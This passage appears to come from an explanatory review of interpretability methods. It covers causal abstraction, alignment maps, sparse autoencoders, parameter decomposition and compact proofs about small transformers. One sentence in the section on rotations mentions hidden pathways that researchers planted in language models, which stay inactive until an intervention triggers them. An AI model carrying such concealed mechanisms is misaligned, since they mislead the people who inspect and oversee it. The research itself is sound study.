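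### Almost any network fits any algorithm

The theorem is about a task, a network and any algorithm that solves the task. Under five assumptions, there is an alignment map with which the algorithm correctly predicts the outcome of every interchange intervention, including swaps of several variables at once:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This holds for text and for digital images.
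2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

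None of these is about how the network arrives at its answers. The second is less demanding than it may look, since Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the design behind most language models, almost surely satisfies it when its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Before anyone intervenes on a layer, it can reach only countably many states, because there are only countably many inputs. The map gives each of these states new coordinates so that no two states share a value in any coordinate. A researcher could then use the value of any one coordinate to look up which run produced the state, and therefore what value any variable of the algorithm should have.

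A swap combines a serial number from the source with serial numbers from the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so Sutter and colleagues can choose which activations it stands for. They work out the algorithm's output for the combination and pick activations from which the rest of the network produces that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them for every combination to get its own. The network gives the same output as the algorithm after the swap because the map already contains the algorithm's output.

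Suppose a network solves the four-bit equality task and meets the assumptions. The base is 0000, the source is 0100, and the researcher swaps B1. If B1 compares A1 with A2, the swap should change the output to 0, so the map for this pairing sends the combination to activations that lead to 0. If B1 compares A1 with A3, the output should stay at 1, so a different map sends the combination to activations that lead to 1. Each of the three pairings gets an IIA of 100% with its own map. The same swap ruled out both wrong pairings earlier, but only because the researcher had already settled which part of the circuit was B1.

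The theorem doesn't apply to the small hand-built network for this task because the network breaks the second assumption. Its first hidden layer is all zeros on both 0000 and 1100. An algorithm that pairs A1 with A3 needs B1 to be 1 on 0000 and 0 on 1100, but no map can give different values for identical activations. So a network that discards information can rule out algorithms that need it, but language models seem to discard very little.

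### Matching networks that cannot do the task

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and finding one might be infeasible in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn three increasingly powerful kinds of map. The simplest assigns individual neurons to variables, the next allows rotations, and the most powerful is a reversible neural network, which can compute complicated functions and can always be run backwards.

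The first experiment used a version of the equality task in which each of the four objects is a list of four numbers. A small three-layer network had learned the task almost perfectly, and the experiment compared it with three algorithms. The first algorithm computes both equalities and then compares them. The second computes only the left equality, then does the rest in a single step. The third copies the first object, then does everything else in a single step.

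Where the network appeared to keep its variables depended on the choice of map. With rotations, the IIA of the two equality algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the equalities were no longer there. With reversible networks, the IIA of both algorithms was close to the maximum in every layer. The most complex maps even got an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

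The copying algorithm was an exception, because its IIA stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible networks were too small, because other tests suggested that the activations did contain the first object's identity.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. In one example, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango. The text ends at "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm picks the name using its one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

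Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. But the non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of all four sizes. They also matched it to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though less accurately than to the random ones. The accuracy may be lower because small models tend to degenerate late in training, when their activations bunch together in a few directions and become harder for the map to separate.

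These results are closer to the theorem than they seem. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but its proof needs that assumption only when a swap leaves the network's state unchanged, for instance when the base and the source are the same input. In other cases the map can supply the answer, whether or not the network could have computed it.

### Is it still control?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that if an object runs a program whenever its physical states can be mapped to the program's states, almost any object runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues, whose own account of implementation is in the spirit of Chalmers's, recognise the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam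 and Searle's argument, because it holds even with Chalmers's causal requirement.

Geiger and colleagues keep their definition and count these matches as implementations in the same minimal sense as before. They point out that each map could, in principle, be used to control the system perfectly. But it may not let us predict new behaviour. Suppose a child has learned to judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If we then replace the faces with arrows, the algorithm predicts success only if the child's mind treats "same direction" as it treated "same expression". Geiger and colleagues think we can expect this when the algorithm's variables are "native to how the system works", but have little hope of it when the variables are foreign to the system.

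This seems right about forecasting, but this kind of control is odd. To build the map in the proof, someone must already know what the algorithm would answer after every swap and which activations produce each answer. An engineer who knew that could set the activations for the answer she wants without using the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the maps were to find. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the copying algorithm, but the same kind of map succeeded with both equality algorithms and the name task. The learned maps also worked on test examples that were not in the training data.

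They did fail a harder test, in which the training and test sentences used different names. The IIA on the test sentences was low. This supports the claim about forecasting, since there is no reason to expect a map to work for a new name if it isn't based on how the network handles names in general. But it also means that, at least for learned maps, control fails along with prediction when a name is unfamiliar.

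### Rotations can mislead too

*Parasite Features* uses a thought experiment about grammar to show that going back to rotations is not enough. A language model normally writes "is" after "the man next to the counter" and "are" after "the men next to the counter". The thought experiment adds one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so nothing the model writes can depend on it.

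Let the direction that controls the verb be −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and let the new neuron be −2 for male and +2 for female. Call the two values $n$ and $g$, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{g+n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{n-g}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both subjects are singular, so $n=-1$ in both sentences. The base sentence is about a man, so $g=-2$, and the source is about a woman, so $g=2$. The researcher gives the base the source's value of $u$, which is $1/\sqrt{2}$, and keeps the base's own $v$, which is also $1/\sqrt{2}$. Rotating back gives $g=0$ and $n=1$, and the verb becomes plural. The model doesn't use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the swap makes it look as if it does. The two values of $u$ differ only because of gender, and replacing $u$ changes $n$ as well because the rotation mixes $g$ and $n$.

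*Parasite Features* defines a parasite feature as any combination of a direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated direction that steers the output. Even without added neurons, real models have directions that track properties they don't use for the task at hand. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found parasite features when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

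These differ from the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted in language models, which are inactive until an intervention activates them. Here the model uses the steering direction all the time. In the example, $n$ ends at the ordinary value for a plural subject, so every later layer behaves exactly as it would on an ordinary plural sentence, and checking whether later units stay within their normal range would find nothing unusual.

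### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can remain possible even when the maps only assign neurons to variables. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

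Researchers commonly look for an explanation either by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting its neurons, or by starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both. Using the first method, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

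For the other approach, they listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested two. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both matched the network with 100% IIA, in a total of 159 different ways.

Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, so the network does not have 159 rival algorithms. An engineer who wants to know where to intervene may care about all 159. The important result for identifying the network's algorithm is that two different formulas both passed.

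The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

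Nobody can run this search on a large network, but Méloux and colleagues ran it on part of one. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Searching only its last few layers, which were very narrow, they found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and it's hard to see why one extra node should decide which algorithm a network runs. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same observations. An engineer could likewise accept either XOR formula if both predict the effects of every intervention she plans to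 make, but she couldn't then claim to have discovered the network's algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes matching a network from locating an algorithm in it. It points out that an exact transformation does not show where the network represents each variable.

### Tests on systems whose structure is known

IIA might also be a poor measure of a causal match. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems for which the correct high-level explanation is known. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, electronic circuits, an old microprocessor and a transformer whose weights were compiled from a program. They also made incorrect explanations for each system to see which measures would reject them.

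They then designed six further experiments, each with a flaw that is invisible in ordinary runs or appears only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of the six. A new measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. In the notation used earlier for exact transformations, it is

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),\ \tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))\big)\Big],$$

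where $D$ measures the disagreement between the two sets of values. Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it isn't limited to values that some input produces. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts really are irrelevant, the high-level variables should not change. Versions of CAE without this last test missed two of the six flaws.

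About 30 random interventions exposed most of the incorrect explanations, but rare errors take more. In the compiled transformer, which ranks the items in a list, one wrong explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest, so the number of interventions needed to catch it grew in proportion to the length of the list. In general, an explanation that is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs takes on the order of $1/p$ interventions to refute, so it can score perfectly on a small sample and still be systematically wrong.

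CAE would be a better default than IIA for anyone who already has an alignment map. But Méloux and colleagues wrote the benchmark's correct maps by hand, whereas in a trained network it is uncertain which map is correct. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex map could still pass.

### An input that does nothing

A match can mislead even when the map is as simple as possible. In *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, Jørgensen describes a causal model with two inputs, X1 and X2. The model copies X1 to an intermediate variable and from there to the output, which X2 does not affect. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1).

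The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before. Jørgensen aligns the first with X2, the second with the intermediate variable and the third with the output. On the two permitted inputs, the explanation passes every test. It correctly predicts both the ordinary runs and the effect of setting the intermediate variable. But it identifies X2 as the source of the output, so it predicts 0 on the input (1,0), where the model outputs 1.

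In the online discussion of the puzzle, one reader suggested adding the condition "X1 = X2" to the explanation. Jørgensen replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism. Another reader noted that for any set of tested inputs, one can build a second model that behaves the same on those inputs and differently on others. Jørgensen agreed and concluded that interpretability researchers should think harder about the assumptions that would make their methods reasonable.

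The puzzle is easy to solve if the researcher can change X2 by itself, which she usually can with a network on her own computer. It is harder to solve in a language model, where two properties of a text may occur together in every example she has, and she may not know how to write a sentence that has only one of them.

### Which maps should researchers allow?

Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually arguing that later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. The Pythia results offer some support, since in the model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they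 may have learned some of the task themselves.

With this restriction, a researcher may miss variables that a network stores in another way. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position as the vector's order of magnitude. When the same symbol appears twice, no rotation cleanly separates the two copies, because both lie on the same line. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, but most of the work they cite assumed linearity, so it was unlikely to find one.

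*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter in one respect. It uses linear maps that cannot make any vector longer, which should stop a researcher from amplifying a faint trace of a variable until it looks important. But the misleading map in the grammar example is a rotation, which leaves lengths unchanged, so it would still be allowed.

A limit on the map's complexity is more flexible, but someone has to choose the limit. In the 410-million-parameter model, a reversible network with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before training began. Reversible networks with one or two layers did so only later. Whether a half-trained model "has" the algorithm therefore depends on how many layers the researcher allows the map. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it, though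 they proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise see no way to avoid some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

Tests on new inputs are attractive because they don't require a theory of how networks store information. They exposed the learned maps for the name task, and the input (1,0) is enough to refute the wrong explanation in Jørgensen's puzzle. But the new inputs must differ in the right way, since new sentences with familiar names revealed nothing. The grammar example would pass with any number of new nouns, because the idle neuron records their gender too. XOR has only four inputs, and the competing explanations are already correct on all four.

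Comparing a trained network with a random one takes little compute and should be routine. If a map scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, as the eight-layer map did, its score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. But the random network's score is not a reliable minimum. The small trained Pythia models scored below their random counterparts, probably because their activations had become harder to tell apart, which has little to do with the algorithm. The comparison also doesn't help to choose between two algorithms if both score higher on the trained network than on the random one.

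To show which algorithm a network runs, a researcher also has to test the rival algorithms, using the same kind of map and the same interventions. But there is no systematic way to list the candidates for a real task, and most studies test only a few that someone thought of. In the XOR network, where the list was available, Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested only two of the 56 formulas, and both fitted perfectly.

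## What should a short explanation be a description of?

Anyone can shorten an explanation by leaving more out, so a preference for short explanations needs some way to count what they get wrong. The minimum description length principle, which comes from statistics, adds the errors to the length. Imagine sending some data $X$ to a friend in two messages. The first contains a model $M$, and the second contains the corrections that turn the model's predictions into the real data. The total number of bits is

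$$L(X) = L(M) + L(X \mid M),$$

and the best model is the one with the lowest total. This scheme is called a two-part code.

Suppose the data are the outputs of a network with ten yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so listing the outputs takes 1,024 bits. To correct a rule, the sender gives the number of errors, which takes 11 bits, and then identifies each combination the rule gets wrong, which takes 10 bits per combination.

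| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all outputs | none | none | 1,024 |
| Short rule, wrong on 3 inputs | 40 | 11 + 30 | 81 |
| Longer rule, never wrong | 100 | 11 | 111 |

The short rule is better even though it is sometimes wrong. With six errors the two rules would be equally good, and with seven the longer one would be better.

Both totals include the bits needed for a perfect reconstruction, but a person who reads only the short rule will be wrong on three inputs. Those errors may be acceptable in a forecast but not in a guarantee, for which the relevant measure is the computation needed to check it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* therefore treats a rule's length and its errors separately. Statisticians add the two partly to stop a model from fitting noise, but the paper points out that a network's weights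 are known exactly and contain no noise. A researcher can decide how much error to tolerate and then look for the shortest explanation within that limit, which is the 40-bit rule if she tolerates three errors and the 100-bit rule if she tolerates none.

### Four things to describe

The length of an explanation also depends on what it describes. For example, one small hand-built network checks whether two pairs of bits both match or both differ. An explanation can list the network's outputs on all 16 inputs, which takes 16 bits, or give the rule that the output depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even.

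The activations in the network's first hidden layer take more bits to describe. For each pair of inputs, both units are 0 half the time, and each unit is 1 a quarter of the time. An efficient code therefore needs an average of 1.5 bits per pair, or 48 bits for the two pairs in each of the 16 inputs. The counting rule cannot replace these bits, because 1100 and 1010 contain the same number of ones but produce different activations.

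A list of activations still leaves out how the network computes each layer from the one before. The network's 36 weights determine that, but few people would accept 36 numbers as an explanation. "Compare the bits in each pair, then compare the two results" describes the computation and is probably what most readers want, but there is no agreed way to measure the description's length in bits.

### Sparse autoencoders as compression

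*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the two-part code to activations. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations into a longer list of mostly zero numbers, and a decoder, which turns this list back into approximate activations. The decoder has one fixed vector, or feature, for each position in the list, and adds up the features whose numbers are not zero. A sender could transmit a network's activations by sending the decoder once and then only the non-zero numbers for each token (a word or part of a word).

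If $k$ numbers are non-zero, each takes $B$ bits, and there are $F$ features to choose from, the length per token is at most about

$$k\,(B + \log_2 F).$$

For one autoencoder trained on the language model GPT-2, $k$ is 65, $F$ is 25,000 and $B$ is 7, which gives 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. An autoencoder could instead have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens and activate one at a time, for which the formula gives about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them, but the ordinary autoencoder has the shortest description either way.) The 2,006 figure is far too low, because it leaves out a decoder with around $10^{602}$ features. The comparison also slightly favors the ordinary autoencoder, which captures only 93% of the variance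 in the activations, while the alternatives lose nothing.

Ayonrinde and colleagues then trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The narrowest autoencoder's features looked like small fragments or blurs, and the widest one's looked like whole digits from the dataset. The features of the autoencoder with the shortest description looked like pen strokes, which many digits share.

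Training an autoencoder to use as few active features per token as possible can make descriptions longer. Suppose properties A and B each hold for 10% of tokens, independently. The autoencoder can have one feature for A and one for B, or three features that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. Splitting them into three lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the average description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, splitting reduces the length from 0.938 to 0.685 bits, so a separate feature for the combination is useful.

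These lengths depend on encoding each feature separately. With the best joint code, both versions would take the same number of bits, because anyone who has one can work out the other. The preference for one set of features therefore comes from a further requirement that a person should be able to understand each feature by itself and then combine the results. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this requirement independent additivity.

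Later work confirmed the problem with counting active features. *C²R* (2026) proves that two common ways of keeping that count low favour splitting features whenever the reconstruction is equally good. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes related failures, such as a single feature for "red triangle" in place of separate features for "red" and "triangle", or a general feature that stops responding wherever a more specific one responds instead.

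Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, kept the compression approach but replaced single features with blocks of several directions. Recording which features are active then takes fewer bits. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000, with three directions in each, takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. Larger blocks also leave smaller errors to correct, but each active block needs more numbers to describe it. In the vision model DINOv3, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions. Reconstruction accuracy kept improving as the blocks grew, so it could not have been used to find this range.

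Fel and colleagues chose how much error to allow by testing degraded copies of the activations on tasks people use the activations for. Image classification accuracy barely fell as long as the copy kept at least about 80% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. So a description of the same activations may need more bits for one use than for another.

Researchers had found separate neurons in InceptionV1, an older vision model, that detect curves at different angles, and sparse autoencoders had divided the angles even more finely. A single block covered the whole circle of angles. This describes much better how the model represents curves, but it still describes activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, likens activations to a model's thoughts and notes that reading them does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

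### Dividing the weights into parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of one direction, $V_c$, the incoming activations contain, and adds that amount of another direction, $U_c$, to the result. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The method looks for a decomposition with four properties:

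- The subcomponents sum to the original weights. The remainder $\Delta$ makes this exact, and training keeps it small.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded ones, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

To find out which subcomponents the network needs, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network that gives each one an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. They then multiply each subcomponent by

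$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can end up at any strength. Training uses some random values of $r_c$ and some that an optimiser picks to change the output as much as possible. This second kind is the "adversarial" part. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing but removing one does, so the method has to count both as needed.

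Simplicity requires a separate penalty because one subcomponent may serve two unrelated circuits, and splitting it in two would not reduce the number of subcomponents needed on any input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours two subcomponents, each needed a quarter of the time, over one needed half the time. They justify this by counting bits. An error in a subcomponent affects every output that depends on it, so the numbers in a frequently used subcomponent have to be more precise. The number of bits required for them grows with the logarithm of how often the network uses the subcomponent.

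### One component per input

The third property may seem excessive. If the network gives the right output with all the unneeded parts removed, why test every other combination?

Bushnaq and colleagues answer with a counterexample. For each training input, someone could make up a component whose weights produce the network's output on that input, and label it important only there. A final component, labeled important on no input, would make the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output using one component per input, but it is only a lookup table. It can be built without looking inside the network, and it doesn't explain how the network reaches its outputs or what it will do with a new input.

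The table satisfies the requirement on the sum, and no decomposition could use fewer components per input. The penalties don't exclude it, because they depend on how often the network needs each component, not on how many components there are. Counting the bits in the components would penalize the table heavily for a large dataset. With only a few training inputs, though, the table would be short and just as uninformative.

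The third requirement, that any combination of unneeded components can be removed, excludes it. On a given input, someone can keep the right component along with a few that belong to other inputs, at full or half strength. The made-up weights of these extra components then interfere with the calculation and will generally change the output.

The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another set accounts for the output on a second input, the two sets together should give the right output on both. Combining sets this way would generally fail for the lookup table.

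The choice of test matters in real models too. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model that predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". They found 14 subcomponents that predict the bracket correctly when everything else is absent but fail completely under adversarial ablation. For a similar prediction one step earlier, after "< u", an explanation built to withstand adversarial ablation kept 162 subcomponents. When announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team wrote that such results cast doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, since those methods usually remove parts at random or try to remove as many as possible at once.

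### How well it worked

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition covers only the roughly 28 million parameters outside the tables that convert between tokens and activations. It yielded 9,972 subcomponents in regular use, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text.

The model predicts text almost as well as the original when only the remainder is removed and all the subcomponents are kept (a loss of 2.72 against 2.71, where lower is better). Keeping only the subcomponents that have some importance at each position raises the loss to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the short description misses much of what the model learned afterwards.

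Adversarial ablation does much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for a harmful combination of ablations, and it could freely remove only subcomponents that were supposed to be unimportant. They measured the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. At 40.2, the altered model gives almost no probability to many tokens that are likely under the original.

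Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect resistance would be too strict. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, for a total of 0. An optimiser that ablates all the negative ones raises the total to 0.5, even though the network was not really using any of these circuits. To discourage this, they make the optimiser use the same ablations on every text in a batch.

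This is a reasonable argument against demanding a divergence of 0, but 40.2 is still a problem because the optimiser had to find one set of ablations for a batch of 128 texts, so it could not simply adapt to the noise in each text. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much more robust decompositions are possible, but they don't know how robust a decomposition must be for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model. For now, they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform in practice.

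In the discussion of their announcement, one of the team acknowledged that the method would also have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

### Editing the parts

A description of the weights appeals to an engineer because she can change the parts it identifies. Bushnaq and colleagues found several subcomponents that become active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely anywhere else. They replaced $U_c$, the direction that one of these subcomponents writes, with a direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

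They compared this with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The decomposition still helped LoRA, since they used the emoticon subcomponent to choose the training examples. They describe their example as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

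Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, made a more demanding edit. Their version of the method decomposes only the parts of a network that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. They applied it to two lines of Python code that a 12-layer model had learned to complete, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When they swapped the directions written by subcomponents specific to each line, the model completed each line with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had optimised the decomposition for removing subcomponents, not rewiring them, so this is good evidence that the subcomponents do what they seem to do. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap on only two pairs of subcomponents, and they regard short memorised phrases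 as an easy case.

The control experiment used only the two lines of code for training. The resulting subcomponents reproduced the model's output on both lines, but removing any of them badly disrupted its output on other text. Most of each subcomponent was arbitrary because the activations on so few inputs never involved it.

The choice of inputs also affects the length of the description. For the same two lines in the four-layer model, the targeted version found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708. The targeted version merges parts that always act together on the chosen inputs, even if they act separately elsewhere. Its description is shorter but coarser, and changing one of the merged parts separately would require choosing more varied inputs.

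A short explanation can also leave out backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number in two separate ways, each sufficient on its own. The decomposition missed many of the subcomponents that did the copying, since it could reproduce the output without them. The omission is harmless for predicting outputs, but an engineer who wants to erase a fact has to find every copy of it. Vigouroux and Sharkey also found preliminary signs of the same problem in how a larger model handles CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

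### From weights to computation

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights is "merely a proxy" for the short description of the computation that they want. Their subcomponents look equally simple if we count only the directions they read and write, but some may compute much more than others. In one theoretical construction, 64 circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide, and eight of the circuits can add up to a single subcomponent. They intended the penalty on frequent use to deal with such cases, but there may be others, and nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

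They also draw graphs of how strongly subcomponents influence one another. These graphs trace the flow of information, but no one could use them to calculate the model's output without running the model, because they leave out the nonlinear functions that combine several influences into one result.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* offers a measure that includes the connections. It represents a model as a diagram of boxes, which are its components, and wires, which carry information between them. The compositional description length is

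$$L(M, I) = L(\text{diagram}) + \sum_f L(f) + L(I),$$

where $f$ runs over the components and $I$ is a method for translating what they do into terms a person understands.

The paper illustrates the first two terms with a made-up classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16:

| Version of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
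|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts, both using a shared component | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour part disconnected from the shared component | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step saves 80 bits by removing one wire and eight weights. The classifier's behaviour stays the same only if those weights had no effect. In that case the shorter description is also more informative, because it shows that the model identifies colour without using the shared component.

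The paper includes a proof that the explanation of a model never needs more than $L(M, I)$ bits, because anyone who has the components, the diagram and the translation method can work out the explanation from them. Researchers can lower this upper bound by reorganising the model.

But the ceiling could fall from 2,096 bits to 1,744 while the explanation itself stays at 500 bits. The table also leaves out $L(I)$, which depends on the reader. If the last step, which saved 80 bits, had also made the components 100 bits harder to translate into familiar concepts, the total would have risen by 20 bits.

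The paper guarantees that compression lowers the total if the code never gives a harder-to-interpret version of the model a shorter description than an easier one. This is close to assuming the conclusion, because choosing such a code requires knowing in advance which models people find easier to understand. The code in the worked example does not meet this condition, but the paper argues separately that disconnecting the colour part makes nothing harder to interpret in that case, which is plausible.

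The rules for reorganising a model also matter. In the strict version, whatever replaces a component must do the same job, but in practice the paper allows a looser version that compares only the behaviour of the whole model. A researcher could then replace the four-bit equality circuit with the rule that counts ones, even though that rule cannot predict the effects of interventions. The paper has a stricter standard for explanations that requires a reader to be able to reconstruct each component from its description, but it tests neither that standard nor the bound on a trained network.

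## What kind of explanation shortens a proof about a network?

"Run the network on every input and count the correct answers" is a short instruction that gives the exact accuracy of any network, but following it can take a very long time. A network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a language model that takes 100 words has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Description length counts the bits needed to write down an explanation and, in a two-part code, its errors, but not the computation needed to check a guarantee about the network. Proof length counts that computation, so a longer explanation can be worth having if it makes the check shorter.

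### Guaranteeing a score

Suppose a network $M$ receives inputs $t$ from a known distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each with a correct answer $l$, and a scoring function $f$ gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for proofs that the network's average score is at least some number $b$:

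$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b.$$

Such a proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network, the program never returns more than the true average. The argument is short and only has to be written once, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

A program that always returns 0 satisfies the definition and takes no time, but its bound gives no information. Running the network on every input gives the exact score but takes the longest. Between these extremes, shorter proofs usually give lower bounds. An explanation of the network is useful here if it leads to a higher bound with the same computation, or the same bound with less.

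A bound on an average can be enough even for someone who needs a network never to fail on some class of inputs. She can choose $\mathcal{D}$ to cover exactly that class, and a bound of 1 then rules out any failure. If the bound is lower, she often still learns which inputs are safe, because programs of this kind tend to certify inputs one group at a time. The worst case matters elsewhere, in how the proof handles whatever the explanation leaves out.

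### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. Each has a single layer with one attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions. The transformers' average accuracy was 0.9992. Gross and colleagues worked out how one of them does the task, confirmed that the others do it the same way, and wrote 102 programs to bound their accuracy.

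The attention head gives the four numbers weights that add up to 1, then sums their contributions to the output in those proportions. An increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so on the input 50, 48, 31, 20, the head puts about 92% of the weight on 50. Each number mainly raises its own score as the answer, so the head in effect copies whatever it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only for the 2,401 inputs where all four numbers are that small. The last number also slightly affects the output directly, without going through the head.

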